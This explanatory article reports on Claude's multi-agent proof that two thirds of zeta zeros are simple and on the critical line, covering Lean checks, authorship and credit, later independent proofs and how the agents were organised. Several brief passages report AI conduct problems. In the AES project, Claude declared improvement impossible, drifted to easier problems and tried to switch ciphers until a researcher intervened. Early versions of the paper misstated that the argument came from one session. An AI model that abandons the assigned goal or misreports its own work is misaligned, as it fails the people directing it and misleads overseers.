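Alpöge and Furman rederived the argument themselves, compared it with earlier work and wrote a short informal note stating the proof for experts. Anthropic's announcement includes a one-paragraph summary for specialists. According to this summary, the decisive step was to treat the zeros on and off the critical line together, in one quadratic form, without assuming that they leave one another's eigenvalues unchanged. The summary describes the calculation with the primes, by contrast, as "no surprise in analytic number theory".

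Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, also read the manuscript. Conrey had used Levinson's method in 1989 to prove that more than two fifths of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Goldston had co-written several of the papers that the new proof builds on, so they were well placed to notice an error or an overlooked precedent. But they read it on short notice, and Anthropic has not published their comments.

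Goldston and Suriajaya (2025) had shown in *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* that if Montgomery's argument worked without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, it would prove that two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the critical line. The theorem's statement, including its constant, was therefore in print nine months before the session, but a way to remove the hypothesis was still missing. Claude's literature search had found Goldston and Suriajaya's work, but its first draft still claimed only that one half of the zeros are simple and on the line.

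### What Lean checked

Claude had formalised the linear algebra before it handed the proof over. Formalising the number theory was the larger task, because the proof relies on several classical results about ζ and the primes, including Weil's explicit formula, the formula for N(T) and the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality.

A Lean theorem can take such results as hypotheses. For example, it can state that "if the explicit formula holds, then at least two thirds of the zeros are on the line", and Lean will accept a correct proof of this even if nobody has proved the explicit formula in Lean. According to the paper that Alpöge and Furman signed, the main theorems have no such hypotheses, because the Lean code also proves the classical results.

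Easley and Claude used Mathlib throughout the Lean formalisation and adapted several results from PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a collaborative project to formalise the prime number theorem and related mathematics. They also had to add two theorems that Mathlib lacked, von Neumann's trace inequality for Hermitian matrices and Sylvester's law of inertia for Hermitian forms. The proof of the two-thirds result depends on both.

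The formalisation covers most of the paper's results:

| Result | Checked in Lean? |
|---|---|
| At least 2/3 of the zeros are simple and on the line | Yes |
| At least 5/6 of the zeros are distinct | Yes |
| The constants 0.6725 and 0.83625, from the optimised test function | Yes |
| The same bounds for each primitive Dirichlet L-function | Yes |
| At least 85.8% of the zeros of ξ′ are simple and on the line | Yes |
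| An average of at least 81.1% simple and on the line for a family of Dirichlet L-functions | No |
| The ceiling of about 0.682 on what the method can prove | In part |

Here ξ is the zeta function multiplied by factors that remove its trivial zeros and its singularity at 1, and ξ′ is the derivative of ξ. Conrey's earlier figure for ξ′ was 79.9%.

The Lean code does not always follow the paper. For distinct zeros, it uses a more general rank–trace inequality with an adjustable constant c. The inequality in the paper corresponds to c = 2. Setting c = 3 gives a direct bound on the number D of distinct zeros:

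2D ≥ 6N − 3N − (4/3)N = (5/3)N

so D is at least (5/6)N. The paper reaches the same bound by combining two inequalities, so the two derivations also serve as a check on each other.

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. For the main theorems, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also uses. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. The list also shows that the main theorems don't depend on "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

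The code also passes comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. Comparator takes a short challenge file that states the theorems using Mathlib's definitions but omits their proofs. It then checks that the submitted code proves exactly those statements, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. A large body of code can change the meaning of a familiar name or symbol in a place readers may not notice. With comparator, they need to read only the challenge file to know what the code proves.

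People still have to check whether the statements in that file express the intended theorem. The definitions take only a few lines. A nontrivial zero, for example, is a complex number with real part strictly between 0 and 1 at which Mathlib's zeta function equals 0.

The definitions are short, but to be sure they work as intended, a reader has to know that only finitely many zeros lie between any two heights. Mathlib's functions for counting a set and for adding up values over it both return 0 when there are infinitely many items. If infinitely many zeros could lie between heights T and 2T, Lean's value for N would be 0, and the theorem would be true but uninformative.

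The Lean proof settles whether the theorem is true, but not whether it is new or important, or who deserves credit for its ingredients. For instance, the paper understated the previous record for distinct zeros, but Lean still accepted the paper's bound because the record is not part of the theorem.

### Three versions in eleven days

Anthropic published the first version of the paper on 10 August and replaced it on 13 August with a revision dated 11 August. A third version, dated 21 August, followed on the preprint server arXiv.

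The revision is about half as long as the 35-page first version. Claude combined the three main theorems for ζ into one and derived them from a single chain of inequalities. It also removed the numerical tables and the account of the discovery. The revision's general history of the subject is shorter, although Anthropic says the revision has "additional historical context". The main change to the history concerns credit for the calculation with the primes.

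In the first version, Claude wrote that Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh supplied every analytic ingredient, and cited Farzad Aryan's 2022 paper only in passing. In the revision, Claude credited Aryan with the first proof that the sum in question has the same value without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's updated post also names Aryan first.

The versions also differ in who takes responsibility for the mathematics. In the first, Alpöge and Furman take responsibility only for communicating the result, and "any errors that remain are the author's", meaning Claude's. In the revision, they accept responsibility for remaining errors, though Claude is still the only named author. By 21 August they were the listed authors and took responsibility for the paper's content, with a note that Claude had discovered and written the argument. arXiv does not allow programs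 to be listed as authors, which may explain the change in authorship. The change in responsibility is more important, because readers can hold two mathematicians accountable for a claim in a way they cannot with a language model.

The third version restored an account of the discovery because several mathematicians had asked for one. It also corrected the statement in both earlier versions that Claude had found the argument in a single session.

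### First reactions

James Maynard told Howlett that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that Claude's proof seemed to provide one. Anthropic agreed with him that such methods would not lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland commented more on AI's ability to do research than on the mathematics.

Maynard also praised Anthropic's post for its restraint and for properly crediting earlier work. Howlett's article appeared on 12 August, the day before Anthropic posted the paper with the fuller credit to Aryan. Howlett does not report that either mathematician had checked the proof, so their comments are better evidence that specialists found the idea interesting than that the proof is correct.

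### Lamzouri's simpler proof

Youness Lamzouri provided a stronger check on 9 September by publishing a different proof of the same bounds. He called Claude's argument "technically intricate" and said that its main mechanism was "not immediately transparent". His proof uses no matrix and no finite family of test functions.

Lamzouri returns to Montgomery's weighted sum over pairs of zeros, but he does not need each weight to be nonnegative. He represents each zero by a function and shows that the weights add up to the squared length of a single combined function, so the total is real and nonnegative even if some individual weights are not.

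He then uses Bessel's inequality, which says that the squared length of a vector is at least the sum of the squares of its components in any set of perpendicular directions. In the plane, for example, the vector (3, 4) has squared length 25, and its component in the first direction alone accounts for 9 of that. By choosing directions suited to the zeros on the line, Lamzouri obtains

number of simple zeros on the line ≥ 2N − (sum of the weights).

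The sum is about (4/3)N for Montgomery's weight and 1.3275N for the Montgomery–Taylor weight, which again gives 2/3 and 0.6725. Lamzouri takes the sum's value from Baluyot and colleagues' theorem, after removing an extra factor from their formula.

The new method also gives two bounds that are not in Claude's paper:

- At least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the critical line or both. At most 11.24% can therefore be multiple zeros off the line.
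- The proportion of simple zeros and the proportion of zeros on the line have an average of at least 83.62%. If only 67.25% of the zeros were on the line, for instance, almost all zeros would have to be simple.

Lamzouri's paper is the best independent confirmation of the August theorem, because he does not work for Anthropic and his proof avoids the most unusual part of Claude's. Conrey and Goldston read his draft too, as did four other number theorists. Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, produced Lean certificates for the paper.

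Other number theorists also took up the result quickly. *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros* (2026), which appeared the same month, includes the pair argument as a fourth way to get lower bounds for zeros on the line and describes Lamzouri's simplification of it.

### Could the theorem have been proved in 2000?

*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) traces the ingredients back further than Claude did. Enrico Bombieri's work on the signs of the Weil form dates from 2000. In the same year, M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu finished a paper that treated Montgomery's sum without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, for a broad class of functions that includes ζ. That spring, all three were at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Bombieri was lecturing on his results.

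Ye proves that someone could have combined the two papers then, 26 years before Claude. Ye's proof gives the constant 0.6725 for ζ and for any fixed Dirichlet L-function. It also means that the revised credit to Aryan may still be incomplete, since Murty and Zaharescu's paper is 22 years older than his.

Ye also needs an inequality, not found in the two papers from 2000, that turns the two totals into a count of zeros. To get it, Ye separates the simple zeros on the line from everything else and uses (q − 2)² ≥ 0 to bound the positive eigenvalues of the remainder, just as Claude does. The main difference is that Ye replaces von Neumann's trace inequality with a shorter argument about projections. This part of the proof is elementary, and a mathematician could have found it in 2000, but Ye's paper cites nobody who did.

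Ye's result therefore supports the view that the theorem is only modestly new. The difficult analysis had existed for a generation, but specialists missed the combination even after Goldston and Suriajaya described what removing the hypothesis would achieve.

Later papers differ on whom they credit. Lamzouri attributes the proof to Claude and its verification to Alpöge and Furman, while Ye writes that Alpöge and Furman raised the bound "using Claude". Lamzouri's wording is closer to the session record, since neither mathematician took part in the search. *Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (2026) cites both the signed paper and Anthropic's post.

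### The ceiling of the method

None of these new proofs raises 0.6725 by much, and Claude's paper explains why. According to its first version, arguments like these cannot prove that more than 0.68185 of the zeros are simple, because they use only the average density of the zeros and Montgomery's pair sums with primes up to about T, and would work for any arrangement of zeros with the same statistics.

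Easley established this ceiling, and Stephen McAleer, whom the paper also thanks, sharpened it. The derivation uses an artificial random arrangement of zeros that repeats with period 256. Its pair statistics agree almost exactly with those known for ζ, but on average only about 68.18% of its zeros are simple and on the line. An argument that guaranteed 70% from those statistics would also guarantee 70% for the artificial arrangement, where that guarantee is false. The search used control objects in the same way, to detect arguments that prove too much.

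The ceiling has weaker formal support than the theorem. Lean's kernel checked many of the inequalities behind it, but some numerical bounds come from a separate calculation with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by computing upper and lower limits for each number. The final averaging step appears only in the paper.

To go higher by the same route, mathematicians would have to evaluate the pair sums with more primes:

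| Proportion of simple zeros | Primes needed up to about | Example for T = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | T^1.04 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.80 | T^1.26 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 0.90 | T^1.70 | 10¹⁷ |

Even the first step, which looks small, goes past T, the limit that also stopped E2 from using more primes. Averaging over many Dirichlet L-functions avoids part of this difficulty because it allows longer sums over primes. The third version of the paper reaches an average of 81.1% this way, but it only outlines the proof.

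A different method can also pass the ceiling. Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had shown that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least 19/27 of the zeros (about 70.4%) are simple, which exceeds the August figure for simple zeros. Rubinstein reports that the computer check of Alpöge and Claude's November proof of the hypothesis finished without errors, so this bound no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

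## What can be credited to the use of many agents

Claude found the theorem using about 60 subagents, but one agent might also have found it with more time. The session provides good evidence for using separate referees and some evidence for giving the second step to a fresh subagent. The evidence that the number of subagents mattered is much weaker.

### Speed and breadth

The steps that led to the theorem came one after another, so a single agent could have taken them all. R4 found the indefinite form, the orchestrator turned it into an assignment, E2 reached one half, and E2-pairs improved this to two thirds. E2 and E2-pairs worked for a little over seven hours in total, and never at the same time.

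But nobody knew in advance which direction would succeed, so the orchestrator had to try many. Suppose each direction had one chance in 30 of leading to a new theorem, independently of the others. With 45 directions, the number of subagents that did research, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (29/30)⁴⁵ ≈ 78%.

This probability is the same whether 45 agents try one direction each or one agent tries all 45 in turn. Working in parallel only saves time, and perhaps not very much. If every direction took as long as E2's, a single agent would need about 160 hours, compared with the 54 hours the conversation lasted.

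The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens, many times more than a model can hold in memory at once, so a single agent would also have to keep its results in files and reload what it needed, much as the subagents did. The main difference is that it might carry its opinions from one direction to the next, whereas each subagent started without them.

The first session also suggests that having many agents was not enough by itself. It used roughly a thousand short-lived agents and produced nothing, while the second used far fewer but gave them longer assignments and earlier reports to build on. The comparison is imperfect because the second session could also learn from the first one's failures.

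### Fresh starts and separate referees

The clearest benefit of using several agents was checking the proof. The referees found and repaired a false assumption that E2 had missed in its own review. But they also had specific points to attack and more time than E2 had spent on that review, so being separate from E2 may explain only part of their success.

Claude recommends this separation in Appendix C of the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, under the heading "Route around the claimant". Claude adds that the finished paper was read by a subagent that had seen none of the session's files. Such a reader is more likely to notice if the paper relies on something explained only in those files.

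Fresh agents also went further than E2 and E2-pairs had each thought possible. Something similar happened in earlier work on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two agents that investigated the same idea for an attack. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work. They kept exchanging messages until they agreed that the attack was effective.

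In the August session, the orchestrator usually gave each direction to only one subagent. If that subagent rejected a good idea too early, there was often no other subagent to reconsider it. Some of the 30 unsuccessful research subagents may have made this mistake, but their published summaries are too short to show whether they did.

E2-pairs had other advantages besides a fresh start, including a numerical target, the eigenvalues of an isolated off-line pair, and the referees' verdicts. E2 had none of these when it stopped, and the orchestrator never asked it to continue. With the same information, E2 might have found the new inequality itself.

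### One run and a partial record

Anthropic has not reported a comparison with a single agent working on the same problem with the same number of tokens. It also described this session because the session succeeded. Similar sessions on other problems may have failed and gone unreported, so readers cannot estimate how often the arrangement works.

Only two of the 60 subagents developed the key ideas. Claude may have needed a wide search to find one productive direction, or most of the search may have been unnecessary. Researchers would have to repeat the session with fewer subagents to find out which.

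The advice in Appendix C has the same weakness. Claude tells readers to "expect the result to arrive sideways", because E2 found its theorem while working on a different problem. E2's experience is weak evidence about research in general, where agents often solve the problem they are given.

Anthropic published only the transcripts of the two successful subagents and selected messages from the orchestrator, so readers cannot tell whether another subagent came close to the same argument.

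Anthropic's transcript of E2 contains 2,051 characters of ordinary messages and none of the model's private reasoning, so it shows the finished argument but not how E2 thought of it. The idea of counting positive eigenvalues may have come from R4's files, from the orchestrator's sketch of an off-line pair, or from the model's training.

Claude also wrote the annotations, after the session. They cite message numbers, so readers can check many of the statements against E2's own documents. But for most of E2's commands, the published version contains only a short summary by Claude. It includes only one of the experiment scripts in full, so readers cannot check the summaries of the programs it omits. Anthropic says its redactions removed only details of the computer system unrelated to the mathematics.

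Anthropic disclosed more about another result from the summer, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, by publishing Claude's reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. In that session, Claude read earlier agents' findings and the criticisms of their work, then proposed and rejected several mathematical transformations before finding one that worked. A similar record for E2 would show much more clearly what E2 took from the other subagents.

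### How other projects used their agents

Anthropic organised its other mathematical projects of 2026 in different ways:

| Project | Organisation | Reported scale | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros on the critical line | One orchestrator, about 60 subagents | 31 million output tokens over two sessions | A non-mathematician set the goal and asked for more |
| Attack on HAWK | Several agents that could message one another | 60 hours, about $100,000 | One researcher gave mostly organisational advice |
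| Attack on weakened AES | Successive agents that built on earlier reports | One billion output tokens, about $100,000 | One researcher built the software and insisted on the goal |
| Formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of agents with a shared plan | Six billion output tokens, 11 days | One researcher occasionally set priorities |

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem used almost 200 times as many tokens as the August result, although mathematicians had known a proof since 1995. Claude had to write every step in Lean, including results that the original proof assumes. Anthropic reports that the finished proof contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

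That task was much easier to divide. The agents worked from a graph that linked each theorem to the theorems it depended on. An agent could choose a statement from the graph and try to prove it while others worked on other statements. Lean checked each proof, so the agents did not have to rely on one another's judgement. No such graph was possible for the August session, because nobody knew what steps a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need.

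The Fermat project is also better evidence about organisation than the August session. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maintained the graph, kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files, and let agents search for existing results in ordinary language.

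This suggests that agents need a reliable way to share what they know, and that adding more agents does not provide one. But the comparison was not controlled. Prove2Me also made the Lean code compile faster, and about 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, had helped design the platform.

Peng's instructions to Claude were about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The researcher on the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures behind the scheme. That researcher mostly advised Claude on practical matters, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use.

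For the AES attack, the researcher had to stop Claude from choosing easier problems. Claude first said nobody could expect to improve on existing attacks. After a message from the researcher, it rewrote its agents' instructions to make them look for new ideas. During the main three-day run, the researcher sent three substantive prompts, one of which stopped Claude from switching to a different cipher. Sumner similarly kept the August session going and raised its target from one half to two thirds.

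The AES figures also suggest that the August result cost roughly $3,100. The AES project's one billion output tokens cost $100,000, or $100 per million including input, and the August result used 31 million tokens. The true figure could be quite different, because the two projects used different models and perhaps different amounts of input.

If the estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic could afford a proper experiment, since thirty sessions of the same size would cost about as much as the AES attack. The step from one half to two thirds would be a good test because it has a clear starting point and goal. Researchers could give the brief for E2-pairs to new subagents and to restarted copies of E2, with equal token limits, and count how many of each prove two thirds. They would need a model trained before the August paper appeared, since a newer model's training data might include the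 answer.

Results from OpenAI, a main competitor of Anthropic, show that little can be concluded from the number of agents alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which summarizes *Quanta*'s reporting, says that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The software may start many agents in response to one prompt, so these results may also have involved many agents.

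### The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Little is public about how Alpöge and Claude organised their work on the full hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports him saying that the work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. The blog Grey Enlightenment points out that he has not said how much computing the work took. The published descriptions do not give the number of agents.

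The human role was clearly larger than in August. Alpöge writes, in a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that he had the agents combine two different ideas from a simplified problem and guided the work to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

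The proof apparently does not use the August method. Alpöge says the proof's argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields. Stepanov's method bounds the size of a set of points by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point. For example, if a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point in the set, the set has at most 10 points.

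This multiplicity is hard to reproduce for the ordinary integers because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to one million would need 1,000 lifts.

The August method could not have proved the full hypothesis. Parts of it could still appear in the 17 million lines, but nothing in Alpöge's description suggests that the main argument depends on them.

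Few people could have checked the November proof by reading it. One expert told *Quanta* that Alpöge's outline made so little sense that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked it. A team of referee agents is no longer needed to establish that a proof in this form is correct, although people may still want agents to explain the argument.

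The November proof supersedes the August bound because it shows that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. It also removes the unproved assumption from Montgomery's 1973 argument, which now shows that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple without using Claude's inequality. Claude's August paper also lists a 2020 improvement by Andrés Chirre, Felipe Gonçalves and David de Laat, who reached 0.6792 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Their bound is slightly higher than the August figure and now holds unconditionally.
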